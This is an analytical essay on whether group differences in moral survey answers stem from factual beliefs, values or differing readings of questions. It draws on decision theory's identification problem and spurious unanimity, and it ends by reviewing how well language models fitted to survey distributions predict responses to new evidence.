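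The comparison may have favored vulnerability because the questions about it were closer to the political issues. Asking whether immigrants are especially vulnerable brings immigration to mind, while asking whether suffering is relevant to morality does not. Similarly, whether people like dogs would predict who buys a dog better than whether they like animals, even if everyone who bought a dog did so because they love animals. A fairer comparison would use equally specific questions about the foundations, such as how much loyalty to the country matters when someone burns its flag.

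Liberals and conservatives also partly agreed about which groups are more vulnerable. Dolan quotes Womick as saying that people on the far right, like those on the far left, rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs. The two sides differed in how far apart they placed the groups. The University at Buffalo's summary understates this agreement when it describes conservatives as seeing all the groups as equally vulnerable.

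Differences in how people use the answer scale could also produce this pattern, though they probably don't fully explain it. Suppose a liberal rates immigrants 5 and CEOs 1 for vulnerability, while a conservative rates them 4 and 2. They may disagree about both groups, or they may agree and the conservative may avoid the ends of the scale. But conservatives in the preliminary studies saw fetuses as especially vulnerable, which a habit of giving moderate ratings would not produce. The ratings also predicted choices between charities, which didn't involve a scale.

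The experiment with 506 people tested whether changing these assumptions changes moral judgments. Everyone read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. One group also wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable, another wrote about how the homeless person might be vulnerable, and the third only read the story. The group that wrote about the executive judged the refusal less harshly than the other two groups did.

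This is better evidence about causes than the correlations are, but it supports the theory less directly than it may seem. The theory mainly predicts that an act seems worse when its victim seems more vulnerable, but at least part of the difference in verdicts came from thinking about the vulnerability of the person who refused to help. Participants may have imagined that the executive was grieving or afraid of being robbed, and excused the refusal without changing their minds about how much it hurt anyone.

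### Is vulnerability a belief about the world?

Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, a co-author of the study, says in the University at Buffalo release that liberals' and conservatives' values "aren't that different to begin with". This follows only if people rate vulnerability by what they expect to happen, and not also by who they think deserves protection.

Suppose two people both think that 5% of police officers and 5% of immigrants in their city will be assaulted this year. One calls the police especially vulnerable because strangers attack them for doing their job. The other disagrees because officers carry guns, can call for help and chose the work. They expect the same assault rates and may agree that officers are armed, but they have different ideas of what makes someone vulnerable. Those ideas may also reflect their values, if one of them thinks that people who choose a dangerous job deserve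 less sympathy. "Vulnerable" seems to be one of many words that both describe and evaluate.

Some of these beliefs are factual, even when researchers can't check them. For example, whether God suffers when someone burns a Bible depends on whether God exists and what God feels. Beliefs about an American flag are harder to classify, because Schein and Gray say that harm involves two minds and a flag doesn't have one. Someone who rates the flag as vulnerable may be thinking of soldiers' families who would be hurt to see it burn, which would fit the theory. But he may only mean that people ought to protect the flag, and then his rating would restate the moral judgment it was supposed to explain.

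Several of the study's findings fit this second possibility. According to Dolan, people who saw children or the flag as highly vulnerable also gave them higher moral status. Those who thought the environment vulnerable felt more moral concern for plants and animals, and those who thought the powerful vulnerable scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism. People might start to care about something because they believe it is in danger, or they might call it vulnerable because they already care about it.

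Even if liberals and conservatives saw the same harm, they might weigh it differently. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes three studies of American and British participants that measured sensitivity to consequences and to moral norms separately. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives, but the two groups did not differ in their sensitivity to norms. This looks like an evaluative difference, though not one that either theory emphasizes. However, participants may have differed in how much they doubted that the consequences in the stories would really happen.

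To settle the dispute, researchers would need to avoid the word "vulnerable" and ask separately about what happens to people and how much it matters. They could ask how many of every thousand detained immigrants will need treatment for an injury this year, and how many of every thousand police officers will. They could then describe the same broken arm for an immigrant and for an officer, and ask how wrong it would be to cause each injury. The disagreement would more likely come from beliefs about harm if liberals and conservatives made different predictions but judged the injuries alike, and from values if they made the same predictions but judged the injuries differently.

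People who already condemn a policy may exaggerate its harm, so researchers would also have to change people's predictions and see whether their verdicts change too, as Wainryb did when she asked people to suppose the opposite facts about spanking. Supporters of dyadic morality would need to say in advance what would count as seeing no harm. A man might say that burning a flag in private harms no person, country, soul or god, give the same answers under time pressure, and still call it wrong. If the theory's supporters insist that he must perceive some harm he can't report, they are arguing like Duncker's follower, who could always find another difference in meaning. Moral foundations theory predicts many people like this man, more of them conservatives than liberals, while dyadic morality predicts hardly any on either side.

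## Why can one set of survey answers not show which source is at work?

People's ratings of flag burning or border detention can look the same whether they expect different harms or care differently about the same harms. An invented survey shows the problem more clearly than a real one, because we know what its respondents believe, value and picture.

Suppose that 70% of people in Group A and 30% of people in Group B answer "wrong" to the caning question. Each person weighs the harm they expect against the benefit they expect, and answers "wrong" when

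$$w_h \times p_h > w_b \times p_b$$

Here $p_h$ is the person's estimate of the chance that the caning does the pupil lasting harm, and $p_b$ is their estimate of the chance that it improves his behavior. The priority weights $w_h$ and $w_b$ measure how much the person minds the harm and values the improvement. One caning can have both effects, so the two chances need not add up to 1.

Three different worlds could produce these answers. In the *facts world*, everyone pictures one light stroke and gives harm and benefit equal weight. People who answer "wrong" put the chance of harm at 0.6 and the chance of benefit at 0.3, while everyone else puts them at 0.2 and 0.7.

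In the *values world*, everyone again pictures a light stroke and puts the chance of harm at 0.4 and the chance of benefit at 0.5. But people who answer "wrong" give harm twice as much weight as benefit, and everyone else does the reverse.

In the *readings world*, everyone gives harm and benefit equal weight and agrees on what any particular caning would do. People who answer "wrong" picture a beating, with a 0.8 chance of harm and a 0.5 chance of benefit. Everyone else pictures a light stroke, with a 0.2 chance of harm and a 0.5 chance of benefit.

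| World | People who answer "wrong" (70% of A, 30% of B) | People who answer "not wrong" (30% of A, 70% of B) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1 × 0.6 > 1 × 0.3 | 1 × 0.2 < 1 × 0.7 |
| Values | 2 × 0.4 > 1 × 0.5 | 1 × 0.4 < 2 × 0.5 |
| Readings | 1 × 0.8 > 1 × 0.5 | 1 × 0.2 < 1 × 0.5 |

The survey results are the same in all three worlds, so interviewing a million more people would only make the estimates of 70% and 30% more precise. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine it, and the source of this gap is not identifiable from verdicts.

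Asking people to rate how wrong caning is would not help much either. If their ratings depend on how far the weighted harm exceeds the weighted benefit, everyone who answers "wrong" will give the same rating in every world, because the difference is always 0.3. The other respondents' ratings would vary a little from world to world, but slightly different numbers in the example would remove that variation too.

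### Changing the facts or the question

Researchers can learn more by changing something and asking again. Suppose everyone in both groups accepts new evidence that a light stroke has a 0.5 chance of doing harm and a 0.4 chance of doing good.

In the facts world, everyone now has the same beliefs as well as the same weights, so they all answer "wrong" and the gap closes. In the values world, nobody's answer changes. People who give harm double weight still answer "wrong", since 2 × 0.5 is more than 0.4, and people who give benefit double weight still answer "not wrong", since 0.5 is less than 2 × 0.4.

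The gap also closes in the readings world. People who pictured a light stroke now answer "wrong", and evidence about a light stroke gives people who pictured a beating no reason to change their answer of "wrong". Everyone gives the same answer while still picturing different acts. A researcher who only supplied information would mistake this world for the facts world.

Now suppose the researcher rewords the question to ask about "one light stroke" instead of supplying evidence. Nobody changes their answer in the facts world or the values world, because everyone there was already picturing a light stroke. In the readings world, people who had pictured a beating now judge a light stroke. They believe the same things about a light stroke as everyone else, so they answer "not wrong", and the gap closes.

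| World | "Wrong" in A and B at first | After everyone accepts the evidence | After the rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 70% and 30% | 100% and 100% | 70% and 30% |
| Values | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% |
| Readings | 70% and 30% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |

Rewording alone can't distinguish the facts world from the values world, and evidence alone can't distinguish the facts world from the readings world. Together, the two tests produce a different pattern in each of the three worlds.

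The tests work this well partly because of the numbers in the example. If the evidence had put the chance of benefit at 0.2 instead of 0.4, even people who give benefit double weight would have answered "wrong", since 0.5 is more than 2 × 0.2. The gap would have closed in the values world too. Evidence that is one-sided enough can make people with very different values agree, so researchers need evidence that leaves the harm and the benefit fairly close.

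Rewording a question can mislead in a similar way. People with different values who had all been picturing a heavier caning might agree about a light stroke, which would wrongly suggest that they had disagreed only because they read the original question differently. A researcher could discover the mistake by also asking about the heavier caning. The gap would reappear there, whereas if different readings had caused it, it would close whichever caning the question specified.

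In real information experiments, people may also keep their verdicts simply because they don't believe the evidence.

### Why more verdicts may not help

The rule for answering "wrong" uses beliefs and weights only after multiplying them together. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 0.4 and gives it a weight of 2 gets the same product, 0.8, as someone who puts the chance at 0.8 and gives it a weight of 1. Asking these two people about many other acts may not tell them apart, because a result in decision theory shows that even a complete record of someone's choices may not be enough.

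In the standard theory, a person doesn't know which of several possible *states* of the world is the actual one. She gives each state *s* a probability $p(s)$, and $u_s(x)$ is the utility, or value to her, of getting outcome *x* in that state. An act *f* leads to the outcome $f(s)$ in state *s*, and she prefers whichever act has the highest expected utility:

$$U(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u_s(f(s))$$

Now choose any positive number $a(s)$ for each state. Multiply each state's probability by its number, and divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Then divide all the utilities in each state by that state's number:

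$$p'(s) = \frac{p(s)\,a(s)}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_t p(t)\,a(t), \qquad u'_s(x) = \frac{u_s(x)}{a(s)}$$

When the new probabilities and utilities are multiplied together, the numbers $a(s)$ cancel:

$$\sum_s p'(s)\,u'_s(f(s)) = \sum_s \frac{p(s)\,a(s)}{K} \cdot \frac{u_s(f(s))}{a(s)} = \frac{U(f)}{K}$$

Since *K* is positive and the same for every act, the acts rank in the same order under the new numbers as under the old ones. A person with the new beliefs and values would therefore make the same choices as a person with the old ones. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, credits this observation to the economist Edi Karni, among others.

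Suppose caning harms fragile pupils and improves the behavior of robust ones. A mother thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a boy is fragile. She counts the harm as −8, the improvement as +1 and leaving him alone as 0, so the expected utility of caning him is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.8. A father thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the boy is fragile, but he counts the harm as only −2. His expected utility is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

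Both parents oppose the caning. The father's numbers are the mother's rescaled by a factor of 4 if the boy is fragile and 1 if he is robust. *K* is then 1.6, and dividing the mother's −0.8 by 1.6 gives the father's −0.5. If the father also values every other outcome for a fragile boy at a quarter of what she does, the two will agree about detention, extra homework and every other punishment. A researcher who recorded only their verdicts would never discover that he thinks the boy is much more likely to be fragile than she does, or that she minds hurting a fragile boy much more than he does.

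This assumes that people judge acts by their expected consequences. Some people think caning is wrong whatever it leads to, and they could give the same survey answers.

### Bets on an operation and an election

The result matters because economists often try to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather win $50 when it rains than when it stays dry may think rain is more likely, or she may have more use for the money when it rains.

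The standard example comes from letters between the game theorist Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, who developed much of the theory. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he can bet on the result. In one of Baccelli's versions, he thinks the two results are equally likely but would enjoy any money half as much if she died. He will then bet as if she were twice as likely to live as to die, so an observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two in three. In another version, he would be so devastated by her death that money would no longer matter to him, and the same observer would conclude that he thinks she is certain to live.

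*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of an experimenter who wants to know what Democrats and Republicans actually believe about who will win an election, to test whether people believe what suits them. Suppose everyone in both parties thinks the candidates have equal chances, but would enjoy money twice as much if their own candidate won. Their bets would suggest that Democrats put the Democratic candidate's chance at two in three and Republicans put it at one in three. The experimenter would report a factual disagreement between groups that hold the same belief.

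Savage replied that the example misdescribes the outcomes, because $50 for a man whose wife has recovered is a different outcome from $50 for a widower. This resembles Duncker's claim that people who judge an act differently may be judging different acts, and it causes a similar difficulty. Baccelli points out that redescribing the outcomes this way would remove every case in which an outcome's value depends on the state. The theory would also have to include impossible acts, such as one that gives Mr. Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

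Other theorists doubt that there is a problem, since both combinations of beliefs and values predict the same choices. That is enough for someone who only needs to predict what people will choose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether two groups disagree about facts or values.

Machine learning researchers have run into the same difficulty with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. A robot, for example, can use it to learn a task by watching an expert. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with methods that economists developed separately for inferring preferences from choices over time. In both fields, many different preferences can explain the same behavior. One application they describe used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travelers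 prefer. Even that many trips may not show whether a driver who avoids a hilly road dislikes hills or wrongly believes the road is slower.

### What has to be added

To recover beliefs and values from choices, researchers have to add an assumption or a different kind of data. They usually assume that utility is *state-independent*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to a person in every state. Any rescaling of the utilities must then use the same factor in every state. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only one set of beliefs fits the choices.

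But choices can't show that the assumption is true. If Mr. Smith would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death, he bets exactly like a man who is more optimistic about her survival and whose enjoyment of money doesn't depend on it. If researchers made the equivalent assumption in the caning survey, that both groups give harm and benefit the same weights, they would never find an evaluative source, even in the values world.

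Researchers could measure people's beliefs separately and use them to work out their values. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, cites research by Adeline Delavande that combined women's estimates of their chances of becoming pregnant with their choices of birth control. Together, these showed how much the women wanted to avoid pregnancy, which their choices alone could not have shown. The method depends on accurate estimates, which may be difficult to get by offering bets to women who care whether they become pregnant.

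Another solution, by Karni and David Schmeidler, is to tell people the probabilities. People compare imaginary lotteries that give the chance of each outcome in each state, such as a 30% chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Mr. Smith's own opinion of his wife's chances doesn't affect his answers, so researchers can use them to work out how much he values money in each case. They can then combine these values with his ordinary bets to find out what he believes.

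This would also distinguish the two parents, whose values differ. If a researcher told them both to suppose that the boy had a 0.2 chance of being fragile, the mother would still oppose the caning, which she would value at −0.8. The father would accept it, because he would value it at 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

Baccelli thinks that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way. This is a problem for economists who want to rely only on actual choices, because nobody ever chooses between living in a world where an operation is likely to succeed and living in one where it isn't. It is much less of a problem for survey researchers, who ask hypothetical questions all the time. Wainryb did something similar when she asked people to judge spanking on the supposition that it worked.

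Tsakas's own method uses bets on something the person has no stake in. Suppose a woman's husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. He is in a drug trial, and she knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. She cares very much whether he recovers, but once she knows the outcome, she no longer cares which pill he took. So the researcher can offer her some bets on the pill that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't, without her feelings about his health distorting the results.

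Say that her bets show that she would put the chance that he took the placebo at 20% if he recovered and at 60% if he stayed paralyzed. Let *r* be her overall estimate of his chance of recovery during the trial. The two figures have to average out at the 50% she knows to be correct:

$$0.2\,r + 0.6\,(1 - r) = 0.5 \quad\text{so}\quad r = 0.25$$

Her estimate of his chance of recovery on the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. This is also what she would have believed if there had been no trial, and the researcher has found it without asking her to bet on her husband's recovery.

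The method would be harder to use for caning, because settling the bets requires knowing whether a caning did a pupil lasting harm, and that may never be known.

These additions also don't address the interpretive source, because decision theory assumes that the researcher and the respondent have the same acts and outcomes in mind. If the mother is told how likely the boy is to be fragile but pictures a beating, her answer will show how much she minds beating a fragile boy, and the researcher may mistake this for how much she minds giving him a light stroke.

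### Agreement for opposite reasons

Groups can also give the same answers for different reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If a gentleman's chance of winning is *p*, he will prefer to fight when

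$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-5) > 0$$

which means that *p* has to be more than five in six, or about 83%. Each of them is at least 85% sure that he will win, so they both want the duel. They couldn't both want it if they agreed about who was likely to win, since their chances can't both be above 83%. They disagree about the facts and want opposite results, but these disagreements "cancel out".

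Economists usually accept the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that the gentlemen's agreement is not a good reason for society to favor the duel, not that the duel should be stopped. They took the term *spurious unanimity* from Philippe Mongin, who wrote about the problem in 1997. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) uses the term for cases in which people prefer the same option for different reasons.

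Spurious unanimity can also occur when people choose a procedure. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want to approve a constitutional amendment and others want to reject it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Both sides expect to win, so everyone supports a two-thirds majority rule.

A survey about caning could show the same kind of agreement. Suppose everyone in Group A puts the chance of harm at 0.2 and the chance of benefit at 0.6, and gives harm double weight. They answer "not wrong", since 2 × 0.2 is less than 0.6. Everyone in Group B puts the chance of harm at 0.6 and the chance of benefit at 0.4, and gives benefit double weight. They also answer "not wrong", since 0.6 is less than 2 × 0.4. The groups give the same answer although they disagree about both facts and values. If both then accept the evidence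 that the chances are 0.5 and 0.4, everyone in Group A will switch to "wrong" and nobody in Group B will. The information that closed a gap in the facts world would create the largest possible gap here.

People can support the same policy for opposite reasons even when they agree on the facts. Mongin imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbor. Everyone knows the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The cynics want the traditions to disappear but don't want the poor to become better off, because the poor might then demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists want to help the poor and keep the traditions. Both groups support the bridge, because each cares more about the effect it likes than the effect it dislikes.

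Similar answers to a question about beliefs don't rule out spurious agreement either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians whose agreement on a policy is spurious even though both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. This could happen if both were cautious and judged a reform by whichever probability was worst for them. One might reject it for fear that prices will rise and the other for fear that they will fall.

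Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that society should have to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. This would exclude both the duel and the agreement about caning. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) requires only that there be some belief that everyone could share and that would lead each of them to the same preference. The duel still fails, but the agreement about caning passes, because people in Group B would also answer "not wrong" if they adopted Group A's beliefs. The paper treats beliefs and values differently on the grounds that tastes can't be mistaken, while at least one of two incompatible beliefs must be.

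People who agree about a probability may still be mistaken, because each may know something the others don't. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is two, which is even.

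*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the proposal that agreement should count when everyone accepts the same probabilities. Under that proposal, society might have to follow a preference that everyone would abandon if they shared what they knew. In Mongin's example, the two people would correct themselves as soon as they heard each other's answers, but survey respondents rarely hear what others answered.

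## What do language models learn when they are fitted to survey answers?

A language model fitted to survey answers is trained on the same kind of data that couldn't distinguish the facts, values and readings worlds. The model may learn to answer "wrong" as often as people in Group A do, whatever their reasons. Researchers have mostly measured how closely a fitted model's answers match people's, and have rarely tested what it predicts when the facts or the question change.

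### Scoring the match

Researchers take a question for which they know the distribution of a group's answers. They ask the model the same question, often after telling it to answer as someone from a particular country. They can get the model's distribution by asking many times and counting the answers, or by reading off the probability it assigns to each option. Then they calculate the distance between the model's distribution and the group's.

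A common measure is *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If *P* is the group's distribution, *Q* is the model's and *M* is their average, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

Suppose 70% of Group A answers "wrong" to the caning question, and the model gives that answer 90% of the time. The average is 80% "wrong" and 20% "not wrong", so the divergence is

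$$\frac{1}{2}\left(0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\right) \approx 0.032$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no answer in common. Many papers report its square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.18 here. The distance between Group A, where 70% answer "wrong", and Group B, where 30% do, is 0.29.

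The measure ignores the order of the answers. If most people say "very wrong", a model that predicts "slightly wrong" scores as badly as one that predicts "not wrong at all". Some researchers therefore also use the *earth mover's distance*, which increases with how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones.

The practice took shape in 2023, when Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from about 1,500 questions in American opinion surveys and Esin Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from surveys in many countries. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), these projects found that models' answers disproportionately reflected the views of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people, and that telling a model to represent a specific country did not close the gap.

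People within a country often disagree too. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions and 131 countries, which gave 28,763 question-country pairs. In 56.8% of these pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, so a model that always gave the most popular answer would disagree with at least 40% of respondents.

### What training on the answers changes

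One way to improve the match is *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a particular kind of data. Wu and colleagues tested a method that Yong Cao and colleagues published in 2025, which fine-tunes a model on response distributions. They trained four models on 730 of the questions and tested them on 1,191 others. Mistral-7B reached a distance of 0.217, the best result in the comparison. But Qwen2.5-7B did worse after fine-tuning, with a distance of 0.539, compared with 0.394 when the researchers only told it which country to represent.

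Sorensen and colleagues had doubted that this kind of training would carry over to new questions, and they were right about Qwen2.5-7B. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports mixed results for 22 new questions on subjects such as public transport and vacant lots. Fine-tuning raised the average variance of the simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the real figure of 0.10, but it did not help the models predict which questions would get higher average answers. The simulated and real distributions still showed a statistically significant difference on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

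Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers too uniform. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then told them to answer as people with particular nationalities, ages and levels of education. After training, all six matched real respondents better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But their answers varied less between countries. On a measure of this variation, real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17 and 32 before training and below 11 after it. When asked how often they attended religious services, 39% of real people chose the most popular of seven answers, and the trained models chose it far more often.

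Zhang and colleagues' measure may have hidden this problem because it compared a model's answers with those of individual people. A model that always answers "wrong" for Group A will agree with a randomly chosen member 70% of the time. A model that answers "wrong" 70% of the time, as the group does, matches the group's distribution perfectly but gets a lower score, because it will agree with a random member only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

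Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same conflict in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They trained models on answers from 210 American experiments with about 400,000 participants. On experiments left out of training, one model matched the distributions of answers 26% better than it had before training, but predicted individual answers slightly worse.

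### Invented people and their reasons

Wu and colleagues also propose a method that needs no training on survey answers. A model divides a country's population into groups by age and gender, plus education, religion or ethnicity where these seem relevant. It invents a person for each group and writes several opinions that such a person might hold. The researchers then use a model to predict how someone with each opinion would answer the question, and average the results.

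On the full dataset, this method's average distance was between 0.267 and 0.287, depending on the model. That is 13% to 25% lower than an earlier method's, but still about as large as the distance between Groups A and B on the caning question.

The score depends only on the final answers and not on the reasons given for the invented opinions, although those reasons seem promising for anyone who wants to know why groups disagree. In one example, an invented Belgian thinks that Germany has too little influence in the European Union because member states with larger populations overshadow it, but no member state has a larger population than Germany. The method can score well by matching the share of Belgians who think Germany has too little influence, even if none of them would give this reason.

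Wu and colleagues also used a larger model to write the opinions. The new texts were quite different from the old ones, yet the average distance changed only from 0.268 to 0.279. For example, both models described a fictional university-educated Argentine man who did not consider air pollution a major problem, but for different reasons. In the smaller model's version, he thought that poverty and crime should come first, while in the larger model's version, he thought that government policies had been effective. The first man differs from other Argentines in his priorities and the second in his factual beliefs, but both could give the same survey answer.

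Giving every group equal weight produced the best results, even though some groups were many times larger than others. Predictions were often less accurate for larger groups, so giving those groups less weight reduced the error. A method can therefore match a country's answers better by weighting its groups in the wrong proportions.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, used real people's answers to the World Values Survey questions that place countries on Inglehart's two-scale cultural map. They turned each answer into a description of a value, then told a model to answer other survey questions as someone with those values. They tested this for the United Kingdom and nine countries at the edges of the map, including Ghana, Japan and Sweden. The method usually predicted a country's average answers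 better than giving the model a nationality or a demographic profile, especially for countries that probably appear rarely in training data.

The simulated people still agreed with each other too much. To correct this, the researchers adjusted the probability $p_k$ of each answer:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the answer's number on the scale. Raising *T* above 1 spreads the answers out but would normally also pull their average toward the middle of the scale, so the researchers chose *β* to keep the average where it was. They set *T* using other questions, and the adjusted answers varied about as much as real ones.

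This correction changes how much the simulated people disagree but adds no information about why they disagree. The descriptions of their values may also reflect other beliefs. For example, a person's answer about abortion can depend on when she believes life starts. If the model treats that answer as a value, it may wrongly predict what she thinks about divorce.

### Patterns across questions

A response distribution describes one question at a time. Suppose half of a country accepts caning and, on a separate question, half accepts smacking. The same people might accept both or, less plausibly, every person might accept exactly one. Both cases would produce the same two distributions.

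Anthropologists use these patterns in a method called *cultural consensus theory*. It measures how closely each pair of respondents agrees across many questions, then looks for a shared pattern behind the agreement. From this it estimates the group's consensus answers, how close each person is to them, and how much of the agreement the shared pattern explains. Durmus and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear what to do" when people within a country disagree, and this method at least measures how much they disagree.

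Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to World Values Survey answers from ten countries on 12 subjects. They compared people with ten language models, each of which answered six versions of a prompt for each country. On both corruption and science and technology, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their consensus matched the human one on at least 80% of the corruption questions, but on fewer than half of the science and technology questions. A developer who saw only how strongly the models agreed might mistake their consensus for a country's shared view.

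The models did poorly on ethical values and norms. Their consensus matched the human consensus on 50% of questions in the five less ethnically diverse countries and 34% in the five more diverse ones. Their answers also agreed with each other less than people's answers did. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences between the ten models.

Patterns across questions can narrow down the possible reasons for a verdict. If people who accept caning also tend to accept smacking, they probably accept both for the same reason. But that reason could be a belief that pain teaches children to behave or a strong concern for obedience, and the pattern wouldn't show which.

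### Unstable answers

Before researchers compare a model's answers with a group's, they need to know whether the model would give the same answers again. Nguyen and Ahmad put ten World Values Survey questions, including ones about God, homosexuality and abortion, to 12 models. They varied the instructions before each question, using three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". They also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation.

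For each model and question, noise is the variation from repetition plus the variation from the instructions. Signal is the spread between different models' average answers. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored, or 42%. The questions about abortion had the highest typical ratio of noise to signal. Because the signal is a difference between models, these figures do not show how the noise compares with differences between human cultures.

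The researchers also placed the models on the cultural map. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, while another model hardly moved. Nine of the 12 were small models that anyone can download, so the best current models may be steadier. However, larger models were not always steadier in this study, as GPT-4o was noisier than its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini.

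This instability is different from an interpretive source of disagreement. The tone experiment changed only the instructions, not the survey question. If a model then gives a different answer about abortion, that isn't evidence that any group of people reads the question differently.

Even when researchers change the question, a model may not respond as people would. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models changed their answers in response to wording changes that don't affect human answers. If a developer tested the rewording about a light stroke on such a model instead of people, the gap between Groups A and B might close for reasons unrelated to what either group pictures.

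### Predicting answers to new facts

The main argument for matching distributions is that anyone with the survey data can check the result. Matching may also be enough for some kinds of representation. An election can fill a council's seats in proportion to votes without anyone asking why people voted that way. Similarly, a developer might reasonably want a model to reflect how many people hold each view without knowing why they hold it.

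The check is less independent when it uses a famous survey, because a model could match a country's answers by recalling them. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, warn that models have probably memorized World Values Survey questions and published results. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that a distribution can seem neutral while hiding the social processes that produced it, including inequalities that exclude some people's views.

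The main argument against relying on a model's match with survey answers is that Groups A and B could give the same verdicts whether they differ in their factual beliefs, their values or their reading of the question. People would respond differently to new evidence or a rewording in each case, so a perfect score on the original question gives no reason to expect the model to predict those responses correctly.

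A good match to survey answers is weak evidence that a language model can predict how people would react to new evidence, because the survey doesn't determine those reactions. The model may still predict them correctly, since it has learned from far more than survey answers, including many arguments about punishment.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three language models with standard regression methods, using data from a climate change experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Participants had received one of 11 interventions, such as information about the scientific consensus, or none. When given each participant's profile, the language models predicted the person's answers with an error of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the regressions. But their estimates of how much the interventions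 changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

The models were only slightly better at predicting how interventions changed answers in countries where they predicted the answers themselves well. The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.10, where 1 would mean that both put the countries in the same order. Choosing the prompt that best predicted answers from people who had received no intervention made the estimated changes less accurate in eight of nine cases.

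The models also connected beliefs to actions too closely. Among real people, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11, but in the models' basic predictions it was 0.39. If a model made a similar mistake about caning, it would exaggerate how much new evidence changes people's verdicts.

Li and Ji used fairly small models and did not fine-tune them, but *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem with GPT-5.1. After people and the model received the same balanced briefing, people's views on questions about outgroups became more moderate, while the model's answers moved in the opposite direction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated people with real participants in a 2017 South Korean debate about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The simulated people were based on real survey respondents,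 but they reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

No published study appears to have tested whether a model fitted to groups' answers correctly predicts how each group's answers change after new information or a rewording. Kolluri and colleagues came closest. They trained a model on three-quarters of the conditions in a set of experiments, where a condition is the version of the text shown to some participants, and used it to predict answers in the remaining conditions. Training reduced the distance between the predicted and real answers by 71%, and the predictions were closer to the real answers than a new sample of participants would typically have been.

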